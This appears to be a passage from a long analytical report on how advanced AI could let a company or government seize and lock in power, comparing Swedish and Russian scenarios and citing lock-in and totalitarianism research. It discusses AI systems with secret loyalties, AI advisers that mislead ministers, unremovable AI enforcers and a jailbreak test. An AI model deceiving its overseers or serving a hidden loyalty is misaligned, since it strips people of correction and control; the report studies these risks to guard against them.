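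Preparations for a coup may be hard to hide. Until now, anyone who built a private army had to recruit thousands of people and spend years buying equipment. With AI, fewer people would witness the preparations, but auditors can read data centres' records, and foreign intelligence services would closely watch whoever built advanced AI first. Improvements in software are much easier to miss, which is partly why Davidson, in Gultasli's interview, calls rapid progress in software the most politically destabilising kind.

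The most serious short-term obstacle for conspirators is that physical infrastructure depends on human workers. A data centre needs electricity, cooling and repairs, and a new ruler needs food deliveries and working railways. Software can replace a tax inspector before it can replace the electrician who keeps the servers running. For some time, conspirators might have superhuman lawyers and strategists but still face a general strike, as Kapp did.

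How long that lasts depends on robots. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to operate and that mass production could bring this below $1. Even at that price, robots would still have to become good enough to do the work, and factories would have to build millions of them. But conspirators would not need to replace everybody. Many people keep working under a government they dislike because they need the money, and a ruler with excellent surveillance could find the organisers of a strike before it began.

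### When the first builder is a company

In Sweden, a private company would most likely be the first to build advanced AI. If the company kept its best systems for its own research, the Swedish government might not know what it had.

The company could gain power by getting rich. In a scenario from Forethought, a company replaces its staff with AI, earns trillions of dollars and builds a huge number of factories and general-purpose robots. The government decides that the company has become a monopoly and tries to break it up. The chief executive has the robots build an army of tiny drones, uses them to attack senior officials and officers, and declares himself head of state.

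This would take a careless government as well as a ruthless executive. Factories are visible, and the government would have to let a private company build the largest industrial base in the country without stationing inspectors in it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think the rules should cover what a factory could make, not only what it makes now. If a robot factory could switch to weapons in a week, the government should oversee it like a weapons factory.

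Supplying the state might be a better way for a company to gain power. A company whose AI advises ministers, guards government networks and controls military drones may not need its own army. If it is far ahead of its competitors, the government may have nobody else who can check its products.

The home government would have strong advantages over an AI company early on. It could send inspectors, refuse permits, cut off electricity, or take the company over. Russia took control of much of the oil company Yukos quickly. Police arrested its head, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, in 2003, and a state-owned company had acquired its main oil fields by the end of 2004. A Swedish government would have to pass laws, pay compensation and answer challenges in court. These requirements protect ordinary businesses from the state, but they would also give an AI company more time.

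These advantages shrink as the government comes to depend on the company. For example, ministers may not get an honest answer if they ask the company's AI whether to nationalise the company.

If the state took over the company, power would remain concentrated, with officials, or one official, in control of the AI. A single national project would have no domestic competitors to race and could protect its secrets better. But Forethought warns that nobody outside the project would have the expertise to look for secret loyalties in the AI, and that a hidden flaw could affect every system the state used. Forethought therefore prefers partnerships between the state and private companies to outright nationalisation. 80,000 Hours says that milder measures, such as more government oversight, can also make it easier for officials to seize power, even as they make it harder for a company to do so.

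### A developer's list of the actors to fear

Amodei runs one of the companies that might build advanced AI first. In his essay, he compares such AI to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He asks readers to imagine that a country of 50 million people appears around 2027, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, and that it can take ten mental steps for every one that other countries take. If Sweden controlled this AI, it would have nearly five times as many of these geniuses as people.

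The geniuses might have aims of their own, but Amodei also asks what would happen if they simply obeyed whoever owned them. He lists the owners that worry him, in order of severity:

1. The Chinese Communist Party, because China is second only to the United States in AI and already has an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state.
2. Democracies that are competitive in AI, because AI needs so few people to operate it that a government could get around the safeguards against using its army and intelligence services on its own citizens.
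3. Other undemocratic countries with large data centres, because they could seize the computers and run advanced AI on them, even if they could not develop it.
4. AI companies, because they have the data centres and the expertise, and some are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users whom they could try to manipulate.

He ranks companies last mainly because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. Many of the steps a company would have to take to build an AI autocracy would be illegal, or at least very suspicious.

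Amodei has a commercial interest in this ranking. It puts his own industry below three kinds of government, and he recommends that nobody sell advanced chips to China, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Quartz reads the essay partly as an attempt to present Anthropic as the company that worries. But he could have left AI companies out, and he says they deserve a lot of scrutiny.

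The ranking also depends on who leads in AI today. Russia has no leading developer, so it would rank low, if it appeared at all. But if Russia built superintelligence, it would have the same combination that puts China at the top. If Sweden built it, Sweden would join the democracies in second place.

Amodei also argues that power could become concentrated without any country dominating the world. If several countries had equally good AI and none could conquer the others, each government could still use its AI against its own people, who would have nothing comparable to defend themselves with. For example, a balance of power between Russia and Sweden would protect the Russian government from the Swedish one, but it would not protect Russians from their own government.

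He would forbid democracies to use AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda at home. He draws a less clear line against autonomous weapons and AI strategists, because he thinks democracies may need them for defence. Allowing them leaves open the routes to a coup that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about most, so the risk of a coup in a democracy would depend heavily on who commanded the weapons.

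### Concentration without a coup

Power could also end up in a few hands without any sudden seizure. 80,000 Hours describes three processes that could lead there, separately or together: the use of AI to take over institutions, the growth of private wealth, and a decline in people's ability to understand what is happening and organise against it.

Governments currently have a financial reason to look after their citizens, because healthy, educated people earn more and pay more tax. If AI companies paid nearly all the taxes, a government could neglect everyone else without running short of money. It might still hold elections, but a four-year term is a long time if technology changes completely every few months. In the extreme case, a company or country could become richer than the rest of the world combined, though copying and trade make that difficult.

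Governments that depend on oil revenue are often less accountable to their citizens, a pattern political scientists call the resource curse. But Norway has been rich in oil and thoroughly democratic for half a century. It already had strong institutions when it found the oil, and it put much of the money into a public fund. This suggests that a country with good institutions can stay democratic when the source of its money changes. Norway is only a partial test for AI, however, because oil did not make Norwegian workers unnecessary and AI might.

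People could also lose the ability to see what is happening. They may come to rely on AI advisers that favour the companies that built them, whether or not anyone intended this. Companies could also use AI to lobby every legislator individually. 80,000 Hours calls this the least studied of the three processes and says it is not yet clear how powerful such persuasion would be.

The guide illustrates this with an invented American company, Apex AI, which starts an intelligence explosion in 2029. The government fears China and puts all American AI development under a council. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032, AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. The president wants to block a merger that would give Apex control of 60% of the computing power behind American AI, but drops the idea when the council's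 economic models predict disaster. By 2035, the executives of the merged companies could take over openly but don't need to, because everything the other council members read has passed through their systems.

No soldier in this story receives an illegal order, so a rule that AI must refuse to help with coups would never apply. More ordinary measures that take effect earlier, such as competition law and independent sources of advice, could help. For the story to happen, nearly everyone would also have to be fooled for six years, including rival companies and foreign governments with good AI of their own. In a less complete version, a few companies get their way on most of the issues they care about, and far fewer people have to be fooled.

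### The checks on a Swedish and a Russian project

What follows applies these arguments to the two imagined winners and is inference.

A Swedish project would begin under many checks. Parliament can remove the prime minister by a vote of no confidence. Ministers may not tell a government agency how to decide an individual case. Changing the constitution takes two votes in parliament with a general election between them. About two-thirds of employees belong to trade unions. The project would also depend on foreign chips, so other governments could object to how Sweden was using it.

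A Russian project would face weaker formal checks, since the president dominates parliament and the courts. But he relies on people with weapons, who don't always do what he wants. In June 2023, the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin seized a military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and sent a column towards Moscow. Few soldiers tried to stop him, and he turned back only after making a deal. The president also has to keep the army, the security services and the heads of large companies reasonably satisfied, which limits his power, though none of these groups protects Russian democracy.

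Once AI could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, these checks would change as follows.

| Check | While people do the work | Once AI can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden: vote of no confidence | Officials and soldiers stop obeying the old prime minister | Works only if AI systems also stop obeying |
| Sweden: independent agencies | Many officials make separate decisions | Means little if every agency uses the same AI |
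| Sweden: strikes | Workers can stop the economy | Costs the ruler little |
| Russia: rival armed services | One can refuse to protect the president, or turn on him | Disappears if robots that obey him replace them |
| Both: foreign suppliers | Can withhold chips and parts | Works until the country can make its own |

A vote of no confidence removes a Swedish prime minister because thousands of people accept that he no longer has the right to give orders. If AI ran Sweden, its systems would need to stop following his orders after such a vote. Auditors from several parties would need to have examined the systems, and people outside the government would need a way to switch them off. Sweden would have to arrange this in advance, while parliament could still insist on it. But an intelligence explosion might take less than a year, and Swedish commissions of inquiry often take longer than that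 to report.

The main danger in Russia would be AI that obeys the existing leaders. The president would probably control the project from the start and could openly have its systems put his orders above the law. He would still need to trust the engineers, since one of them could make the AI secretly loyal to someone else. He might want audits for secret loyalties as much as any democrat would, but the auditors would report to him. His generals and security chiefs would have the best reason to resist, because the robots would replace them first, but they would have to act while he still needed them.

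In Sweden, secret loyalties and exclusive access would probably be more dangerous than open obedience to the prime minister, because a prime minister who demanded a personal army of robots would quickly lose office. A company that offered every ministry the world's best AI at a reasonable price would be popular, and few politicians would want to defend to voters a decision to buy some of Sweden's AI from a competitor whose systems were less advanced.

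## Why lasting concentration of power is counted as a catastrophe

If a Swedish company used AI to take over Sweden, or a Russian president used it to rule neighbouring countries, many people would lose their freedom but most would probably survive. Some researchers still put such outcomes in the same class as nuclear war or a pandemic that kills billions, mainly because of how long the new order might last.

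### What counts as concentrated power

Rose Hadshar's *New 80k problem profile*, which announces her 80,000 Hours guide to extreme power concentration, describes the risk as AI enabling a small group to gain huge amounts of unchecked power over everyone else. Concentration therefore depends on how few people hold power, how much they control, and whether anyone can remove them. In the extreme case, a handful of people make every important decision about the future and nobody can stop them.

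The world is far from such a concentration of power today. According to 80,000 Hours, no country accounts for more than a quarter of world output, and no company's revenue equals even 1% of it. Walmart, the largest company by revenue, takes in about 0.6%, which overstates its size because much of that money goes to its suppliers.

Inequality is related to concentrated power but differs from it. The three richest men in the world have about $1 trillion between them, while more than 800 million people live on less than $3 a day. But rich people still have to obey courts and pay taxes, at least in countries where the law works. A Swedish AI company that earned most of the world's income would be a borderline case. Sweden would have extreme inequality if parliament could still tax the company or break it up, but the company's owners would hold concentrated power if ministers no longer dared to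 try.

Dictatorship is common, since almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. But an ordinary dictator rules only one country, can be overthrown by his own generals, and eventually dies. A Russian ruler whose AI made him impossible to overthrow, but who controlled only Russia, would be a borderline case, because Russians would have no way out but people in a distant country such as Brazil might hardly notice.

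A hegemon is a state much stronger than the others, but the others can still refuse its demands. France, for example, opposed the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 and suffered little for it. Suppose Sweden banned every other country from building advanced weapons and could enforce the ban, but left their schools, taxes and elections alone. Sweden would be more than a hegemon because other countries could not refuse the ban, though they would still run most of their own affairs.

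Loss of control means that no human can correct what AI systems do. The difficult case is a ruler who approves whatever his AI recommends because he no longer understands the alternatives. He formally holds all the power but may have none in practice. 80,000 Hours accepts that loss of control and concentration of power can't be cleanly separated, and expects many scenarios to include some of both.

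### Why permanence matters most

The textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but people can eventually recover, and existential if humanity can never recover its full potential. Its examples of existential risks include human extinction and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* cites the philosopher Toby Ord's similar category of an enforced dystopia from which humanity cannot escape.

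Between 1975 and 1979 the Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of all Cambodians. Vietnam's army then drove them from power, and the survivors could begin to rebuild. A much milder regime might make everyone's life a tenth worse than it would otherwise be. If it lasted 1,000 years, the total loss would equal a century in which nobody's life had any value, and if it lasted a million years, the loss would equal 100,000 such years.

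This calculation gives harm to people in the distant future the same weight as harm to people alive now, and not everyone accepts that. Someone who cared only about the next hundred years would think a permanent tyranny was no worse than one that lasted a century.

Permanence is also bad because nobody can correct a mistake. 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine that the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy. Most Romans, for example, accepted slavery. A ruler could sincerely believe such a policy was right, and a small group in power might never ask whether it was wrong. When many people share power, some are likely to question accepted ideas or try other ways of living, and the rest can learn from the results.

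Philosophers disagree about whether a kind and competent dictatorship would be bad in itself. Some think having a say in how one is governed is valuable for its own sake. Others value it only as a protection against tyranny, so they would have little objection to a dictator who could guarantee everyone a good life forever. In practice, he could change his mind, and nobody could hold him to the guarantee.

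80,000 Hours is not very convinced by the several reasons it considers for thinking the result might be tolerable. One is that AI could make everyone rich if the rulers were willing to share. Another is that a ruler whose position was completely safe would have no practical need to jail his critics. The history of totalitarianism counts against the second. In *The Totalitarian Threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan writes that the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century killed more than 100 million civilians, and that only a small fraction of the brutality was necessary to keep power. Most of it was meant to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants of the state, and a ruler with that aim would have no reason to stop once he was safe.

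### How past regimes ended

Caplan's chapter appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom co-edited. In draft excerpts posted on the economics site Econlib (2005), Caplan wrote that the best thing about totalitarian regimes is that the main ones did not last. Nazi Germany lasted twelve years before it lost the war. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives and began to introduce markets. Caplan asks whether such regimes are bound to be short-lived or the world was lucky.

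Caplan's answer depends on succession. The founder of a totalitarian state usually believes in it, but his successors may not. To last, a regime could keep its future leaders away from foreigners and foreign ideas, but it would then fall behind richer and more inventive rivals. If it lets future leaders study and trade abroad, they see that other people live better, and some stop believing in the regime. He calls this the totalitarian dilemma.

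A world government would not face this dilemma, because it would have no rivals to fall behind and no foreign example to hide from its citizens. Caplan therefore sees danger in technology that helps solve the problem of succession and in political movement towards world government.

Three regimes are a small sample, and North Korea fits Caplan's theory less well. Power there has passed from father to son twice, in 1994 and 2011, even though neighboring South Korea is rich and free. Kim Jong Un reportedly spent part of his childhood at school in Switzerland, and he kept his family's system anyway. Caplan may therefore have overestimated how much foreign influence weakens a determined dynasty. But North Korea's isolation has kept it poor, as his dilemma predicts, and the country has needed Chinese support, whereas a world government would not need outside support.

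In the chapter, Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more, a figure he later quotes in a post on Econlib (2008). If the risk were spread evenly over the next thousand years, it would be about 0.5% per century. He puts the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and 25% if it falls to one.

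Caplan admits that the 5% involves guesswork. It is not an estimate of the danger from AI, and it excludes a lasting world dictatorship that is not totalitarian. The gap between his two conditional figures is more informative than the 5% because it shows how much his estimate depends on other countries existing.

80,000 Hours considers extreme concentration of power likely enough to be very concerning but gives no probability for it. The forecasts it cites cover events that could contribute to such concentration. In a survey, the median AI researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive technological progress within two years of human-level machine intelligence. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 30% chance that a G20 country will field a lethal AI weapon with no human in the loop by 2030. Either event could happen without anyone gaining unchecked power.

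### How AI could preserve a regime

AI could remove each of the weaknesses that ended earlier regimes. A government run by AI could keep pursuing a dictator's aims after his death. Strikes and uprisings would achieve little if machines did all the work and fighting. If one state dominated the world, no foreign army could overthrow its government, as Vietnam's did in Cambodia. 80,000 Hours adds that a regime might become permanent even in a world with several great powers. If AI let states make promises they could never break, a regime could use threats to force the others to recognise it forever.

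Researchers use "lock-in" for a state of affairs that has become extremely hard to change for a very long time. *What is lock-in* compares several definitions. A broad one covers any property of the world that will very probably last for a very long time. A narrower one, from the physicist Jess Riedel, applies when AGI runs a singleton whose values do not change. The broad definition includes good outcomes, such as a permanent worldwide ban on slavery, and doesn't require a small group of rulers.

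Riedel, Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman make the main case that AI could produce lock-in, in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). In outline, the argument has four steps:

1. Computers can store a detailed record of a set of values, or of a mind that holds them, almost without error.
2. AI systems can understand those values and faithfully act on them.
3. An institution made up of such systems can keep comparing them with the stored originals and replace any that have changed.
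4. If the institution has most of the world's economic and military power behind it, it can defeat anyone who wants to change its aims.

They conclude that it would be possible for such an institution to last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, though people might never choose to build one.

The first step, that an institution could preserve digital information for a very long time, is the easiest to defend. Suppose a record contains a billion bits (ones and zeros), and each bit in each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year. With one copy, about 1,000 bits would be wrong after the first year. With three copies, a computer could compare them every year and restore each bit to the majority value. A bit would then be lost only if it flipped in at least two copies in the same year, which has a chance of about 3 in a trillion. The institution would lose one bit about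 every 330 years on average, or about every 100 million years with five copies. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so it doesn't cover a saboteur who alters every copy at once.

However, the meaning of a text can change even when its words are preserved. In 1896 the US Supreme Court decided that racial segregation was compatible with the constitutional promise of equal protection. In 1954 it decided that segregated schools were not, although the wording of the promise was the same. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution could store minds as well as text, such as detailed computer copies of trusted people's brains. It could wake a fresh copy to answer each hard question, so that no copy ran for long enough to change its views. But somebody would have to describe the modern world to each copy, and how they described it might determine the answer.

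The second step assumes that developers can make AI do what they intend, even when it is far more capable than they are. If they cannot, they could lose control of it, and the aims that last could be ones nobody chose. Progress on making AI obedient would therefore reduce the risk of losing control but make deliberate lock-in easier.

Conflict inside the regime is another possible weakness. Human empires often broke up because generals and heirs wanted different things. AI systems copied from one original would have less to fight about, though two copies with the same goals could still disagree about how to achieve them. Conflict among the human rulers might be a bigger problem. If ten people shared control of the institution, any of them might plot against the others, and the fight could damage the institution.

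Rulers can also change their minds. The Indian emperor Ashoka publicly regretted his conquest of Kalinga in the third century BCE and turned to Buddhism. If a ruler keeps the power to revise the institution's aims, its values may change even if the regime lasts. To lock in his values, he has to give up that power, including over matters he hasn't thought about yet. Many rulers would probably refuse. But one who feared his successors more than his own mistakes might agree, as might a group of rulers who did not trust each other.

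Small weaknesses add up over long periods. Suppose copying errors, internal conflict and changed minds each have a 1-in-10,000 chance of ending the regime in any year. Together they give it an even chance of surviving for about 2,300 years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the combined risk would have to stay below about 1 in 1.4 million a year. No human institution has come close to that, so the claim that a regime could last millions of years depends on AI being extraordinarily reliable. Lasting 2,300 years requires much less reliability, and a regime that did so would meet Caplan's definition if it were totalitarian and ruled the world.

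### Where concentration fits among AI risks

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) divides the dangers into malicious use, AI races, accidents inside organisations, and rogue AI that escapes human control. It puts concentration of power under malicious use, together with bioterrorism and propaganda, because the concern is people who use AI for surveillance and censorship to make their power irreversible. It also counts a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe, even if nobody dies in creating it.

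Two of the dangers in this grouping conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the skill, training and equipment to create new pathogens, and they expect AI assistants to raise that number greatly. A single reckless group might cause a disaster. If ten groups had a dangerous AI system and each had a 1% chance of misusing it in a given year, the chance of at least one misuse that year would be about 10%. With 100 groups, it would be about 63%. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend restricting access to the most dangerous systems.

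But restrictions leave fewer people in control of those systems. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that governments could overreact to terrorism by reserving AI for a trusted minority and surveilling everyone else, which could lead to a totalitarian regime that AI then helped to entrench. They also recommend holding developers legally liable for harm, which gives companies a reason to be careful without giving anyone a monopoly, and putting general-purpose AI under public control, which helps only if the public actually controls the government.

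Grey and Segerie instead classify power concentration and value lock-in as systemic risks, which arise from the way AI changes society, possibly without anyone intending them. Prevention therefore can't rely only on police and auditors looking for a plotter, because power could also concentrate in a few companies whose products customers prefer.

*Here Are The Pathways*, a survey of routes to lock-in, includes one in which developers succeed in making AI follow their values, but those values are bad. It also notes that little empirical work exists on AI-enabled coups. 80,000 Hours knows of only a few dozen people who work on AI-driven concentration of power, and as of September 2025 it knew of just one public round of grants for the subject, worth $4 million.

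### The case for a single dominant power

Concentrated power could also prevent catastrophes. Bostrom's case for a singleton is that independent states often do things that leave all of them worse off. Each country gains by burning cheap coal or building more missiles, whatever the others do, but all of them then suffer from climate change or an arms race. A singleton could make one rule for everyone and enforce it.

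In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom applied similar reasoning to dangerous inventions. If somebody discovered an easy way for one person to destroy a city, ordinary policing would eventually fail, and worldwide surveillance might be one of the few remedies. A commenter on the essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* objects that Bostrom analyses global surveillance and does not offer it as a cure for everything, though his analysis is sometimes mistaken for a recommendation. Another participant suggests that very good vaccines or protective equipment would also be enough against an engineered disease, and the commenter agrees that many solutions are possible.

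80,000 Hours accepts that concentrating power could reduce other dangers from AI. A developer with no competitors would feel less pressure to neglect safety, a world with one military power would have no wars between great powers, and fewer people would have access to biological weapons. But the prospect of gaining that much power could make the race for it more reckless. Some safeguards also reduce both kinds of risk. For instance, the same audits can reveal whether an AI system has aims of its own or a secret loyalty to its maker.

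A newer argument, from 2026, is that a dominant power could enforce a long pause in AI development. Once one country or coalition could disarm all the others and detect secret projects, fear of a rival would no longer be a reason to race towards superintelligence. The winner could stop at AI roughly as capable as the best human experts, use it to keep the peace, and leave the decision about superintelligence to later generations. Watching for illegal data centres is a narrow job, so people could trust an AI system with it long before they could trust a superintelligence with the whole future. On this view, an agreement to pause earlier would be even better, and the enforced pause is a fallback if there is no such agreement.

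The main weakness of a pause is that the winner would have a motive to keep building better AI. Doing so would have just given its leaders enormous power, and nobody else could make them stop. The AI systems that enforced the pause would also have to be strong enough to defeat any human army. Otherwise, a large country could switch them off and resume AI development. If those systems had a flaw in their aims, people might be unable to fix it. A pause could also turn into lock-in if the rulers liked the world as it was.

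Critics of world government think it could be worse than the problems it is meant to solve. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* points out that people can now escape a bad government by moving to another country, but could not escape one that ruled the whole world. It also warns that a world government could become authoritarian or totalitarian. Caplan likewise thinks that people who want a world government to protect them from global catastrophes could be preparing the way for a greater threat.

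Two readers of Caplan's 2005 post argued about whether a constitution could prevent this. One thought a planned world democracy would be fairly safe, partly because a would-be dictator would have no foreign enemy to justify emergency powers. The other replied that governments already ignore their constitutions and would do so more readily if their subjects had nowhere else to go. The second argument seems stronger, because a government without foreign enemies can still claim that terrorists or traitors threaten it.

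### What could make such a power acceptable

Suppose Sweden gained the ability to dominate the world and wanted to use it only to stop others from building superintelligence and weapons of mass destruction. People in Brazil would have good reason to ask for at least four limits:

- **A narrow task.** Sweden could inspect data centres and weapons laboratories, but could not make laws about Brazilian taxes, religion or schools.
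- **Separate countries.** Brazilians would keep their own government and could move elsewhere if it treated them badly.
- **An end date.** Sweden's powers would expire after, say, 30 years unless most of the world agreed to renew them.
- **A way to remove it.** People outside Sweden could switch off the systems that enforced its rules.

Separate countries would preserve some of the foreign examples that Caplan considers important, but not the military competition that forced totalitarian states to take notice of them. An end date addresses lock-in most directly, but only if somebody can make Sweden leave. The arrangement therefore depends on the last limit, a way for other countries to switch off the enforcers, which is also the hardest to design. If any one country could switch them off, a government that wanted to build a superintelligence would do it. But a single ally of Sweden could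 keep them running forever if every country had to agree.

A voting rule between these extremes does much better. Suppose nine countries each hold a key, and each has a 10% chance of coming under a government that would misuse it. The chance that at least one would is about 61%. If six keys are needed to switch the system off, bad governments would need at least four keys to block a justified shutdown, and the chance of that is about 0.8%. They would need at least six to force a harmful shutdown, and the chance of that is less than 0.01%.

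These figures are based on the assumption that the nine governments go bad independently. If all nine took advice from the same Swedish AI, whoever controlled that AI might effectively hold every key. The countries would need AI advisers that Sweden had not built, and engineers of their own who could check that the switch still worked. They would also have to install the switch before Sweden became dominant, because afterwards they could not force Sweden to accept it.

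## Whether it matters which country wins

If they had to choose, most outsiders, especially Estonians and Ukrainians, would probably prefer a world dominated by Sweden to one dominated by Russia.

There are good reasons to prefer that Sweden wins. Swedish leaders answer to voters, courts and newspapers, so they can lose office for abusing their power. Vladimir Putin has led Russia as president or prime minister since 1999, and the constitution now lets him stay until 2036. Swedes also have legal rights that their government would have to repeal or openly violate before it could use AI to control them. They can criticize government policy without going to prison, whereas Russians can get up to 15 years for spreading what the state considers false information about its army. A government that tolerates critics is more likely to discover its mistakes, which is especially important if its decisions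 could last for centuries.

This argument depends on two questionable assumptions: that Swedish institutions would protect people outside Sweden, and that they would still work once Sweden was more powerful than any country in history.

### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) makes a similar argument about the United States and China. It describes two imagined versions of the year 2028.

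In the first scenario, the American government has tightened its controls on advanced chips and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models by training on their answers (distillation). American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead, so China has no models comparable to the best American ones of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the time to set rules for the technology. In the second scenario, the American government has done too little, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. The Chinese government puts AI to use faster than its rivals, sells cheap systems around the world, and automates repression.

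Anthropic supports its view of the Chinese government by citing Xinjiang, where security agencies combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications. It also compares safety practices, noting that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. In an American government test that used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

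Anthropic would profit from its own advice. Tighter chip controls would slow its Chinese competitors, a crackdown on distillation would protect its models, and it also wants the government to promote American AI abroad. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have spread the idea of a race with China through newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. A commercial interest doesn't make an argument wrong, and plenty of evidence about Xinjiang comes from sources other than AI companies. But that interest may help explain why Anthropic leaves out a third scenario, in which a democracy wins and misuses its power, even though its chief executive ranks democracies second among the owners of AI that worry him.

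An American order in June 2026 barred foreigners, including citizens of allied democracies, from Anthropic's best systems, and none of them had a vote on it.

Anthropic also assumes that the leading country's values will shape the technology everywhere. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* argues that neither the United States nor China is likely to gain a big enough lead for that to happen. If that is right, the winner's character will matter mostly to its own citizens and its weaker neighbours.

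### Foreigners under a constitutional government

In the 1950s, Britain had universal suffrage, independent courts and a free press. It also ruled Kenya, where people had no vote in British elections and the Mau Mau movement was fighting to end British rule. Colonial forces killed tens of thousands of rebels and held an estimated 150,000 people in camps, according to DW's *Colonial abuse costs Britain* (2013).

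British institutions eventually helped prisoners in Kenya's detention camps. In 1959, guards at the Hola camp beat eleven prisoners to death, and officials at first blamed the drinking water. Newspapers and members of parliament from both main parties challenged this story, and one Conservative argued that Britain could not have one standard for Africans and another at home. The scandal helped close the camps sooner, and Kenya became independent in 1963.

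Compensation took another fifty years. The UK government's *Statement to Parliament on settlement of Mau Mau claims* announced a settlement worth £19.9 million, including legal costs, for 5,228 people. That is about one claimant for every 29 people held in the camps. The BBC's *Mau Mau torture victims to receive compensation* reported that only living survivors were paid, that they received about £3,000 each, and that Britain still did not accept legal liability.

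Sweden also has a colonial history, though a much smaller one. It took over the Caribbean island of Saint-Barthélemy in 1785, abolished slavery there in 1847, and sold the island to France in 1878. The historian Fredrik Thomasson, one of the few researchers to study Sweden's misdeeds there, writes in a 2020 project description that they are "hard to join with the Swedish self-image". Thousands of enslaved people lived under the colony's laws, according to Uppsala University's *Slavery, Abolition and Archipelagic Connections in the Swedish Caribbean*. In Uppsala University's *Different laws in force in Sweden’s Caribbean colony* (2025), Thomasson says the island's courts treated rape, extramarital sex and illegitimate children very differently from courts in Sweden. Sweden adopted a constitution in 1809 that divided power between king and parliament, but slavery on the island lasted another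 38 years.

Both governments gave people in their colonies fewer rights than people at home. So what matters for Brazilians is whether they would have any rights against a dominant Sweden, not how well Sweden treats Swedes.

People living under Swedish control abroad might be able to bring a case to the European Court of Human Rights. Sweden is subject to the court, which ruled in 2011 that Britain had to answer for killings by its soldiers in Iraq. Russians and people in territory that Russia controls have had no such protection against new abuses since Russia left the court's jurisdiction in 2022. But the court has no police force, and if Sweden became too powerful for any other country to resist, it could ignore the court's rulings.

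Kenyans also had advantages that people under a dominant Sweden might lack. Their resistance made the colony expensive to hold, and Britain was weakening relative to other powers. If AI made occupation cheap and Sweden had no rivals, Swedish voters' only reason to object would be concern for foreigners.

### Restraint with and without great power

Sweden has already turned down one powerful technology, nuclear weapons. Its military researchers began studying them in 1945, and planners later considered an arsenal of about a hundred. Opponents within the governing Social Democratic Party fought the idea in public, and many officers came to prefer spending the money on conventional forces. Sweden gave up the option and signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

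This is good evidence that public debate can restrain a democracy. But a hundred bombs would not have let Sweden rule anyone. They would have been expensive, they might have made Sweden a target, and Swedish leaders had reason to expect American help in a war with the Soviet Union. Sweden would gain much more from a superintelligence and would find it harder to refuse.

Sweden behaved differently when it had the chance to expand. In the seventeenth century it had little more than a million people but one of Europe's best armies. It invaded Germany in 1630, gained territory there in 1648, and took Scania from Denmark in 1658. In 1678 King Charles XI ordered his troops to burn every farm in Örkened, a Scanian parish that had sheltered pro-Danish fighters, and to kill every man there who could carry a weapon.

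Sweden had a parliament in which even peasants were represented, but it approved many of the taxes that paid for the country's wars, and in the 1680s it accepted that Charles XI could rule as an absolute monarch. Parliament took much of the power back only after 1718, when Sweden was losing its empire to Russia and other enemies, and a Sweden that dominated the world would have no such enemies.

Modern Sweden is far more democratic, so its seventeenth-century empire is weak evidence of what it would do today. But the empire does show that a peaceful record can depend on a lack of opportunity. *The Swedish Slave Trade Efforts at the Turn of the Nineteenth Century* likewise argues that Sweden sent out few slaving voyages because it acquired a colony late and because of its politics after King Gustav III's death in 1792, not because its merchants lacked ambition.

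Autocrats sometimes show restraint too. In 1989, Mikhail Gorbachev let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall without sending in the Soviet army, although his predecessors had used it in Hungary and Czechoslovakia. The Soviet economy was in trouble and he wanted better relations with the West, but another Soviet leader might have used the army anyway. Both a leader's character and a country's institutions can therefore matter.

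Psychologists have tested on a small scale whether power makes people selfish. In an experiment published in 2015, Samuel Bendahan and three colleagues divided 478 people into leaders and followers. The leaders decided how much real money everyone received, and could choose options that raised their own pay but lowered the group's total. Leaders with three followers chose these options more often than leaders with one, and so did leaders who had more options to choose from. In a second experiment, with 240 people, those who scored higher on honesty behaved better at first, but over repeated rounds power affected them too.

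Katherine DeCelles and three colleagues found a more mixed result in 2012. They asked 102 students to write about either a time they had felt powerful or an ordinary day. Each student could then take up to ten points from a shared pool. More points meant a better chance of winning a $100 lottery, but if the group took too many, nobody could win. Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points. Among those who had written about power, students who cared little about being moral took about 7.5 and students who cared a lot took about 5.5, so power seemed to strengthen whatever tendency they already had.

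Both experiments are weak evidence about world domination. The sums were small, the games were short, and no leader had to face voters, generals or a free press. Writing about power is also very different from having it, and many experiments that use such writing exercises have failed when other researchers repeated them. Still, the results give some reason not to rely on a winner's good character alone, since Bendahan's honest leaders got worse and DeCelles's students differed greatly from one another.

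### The debate about American and Chinese AGI

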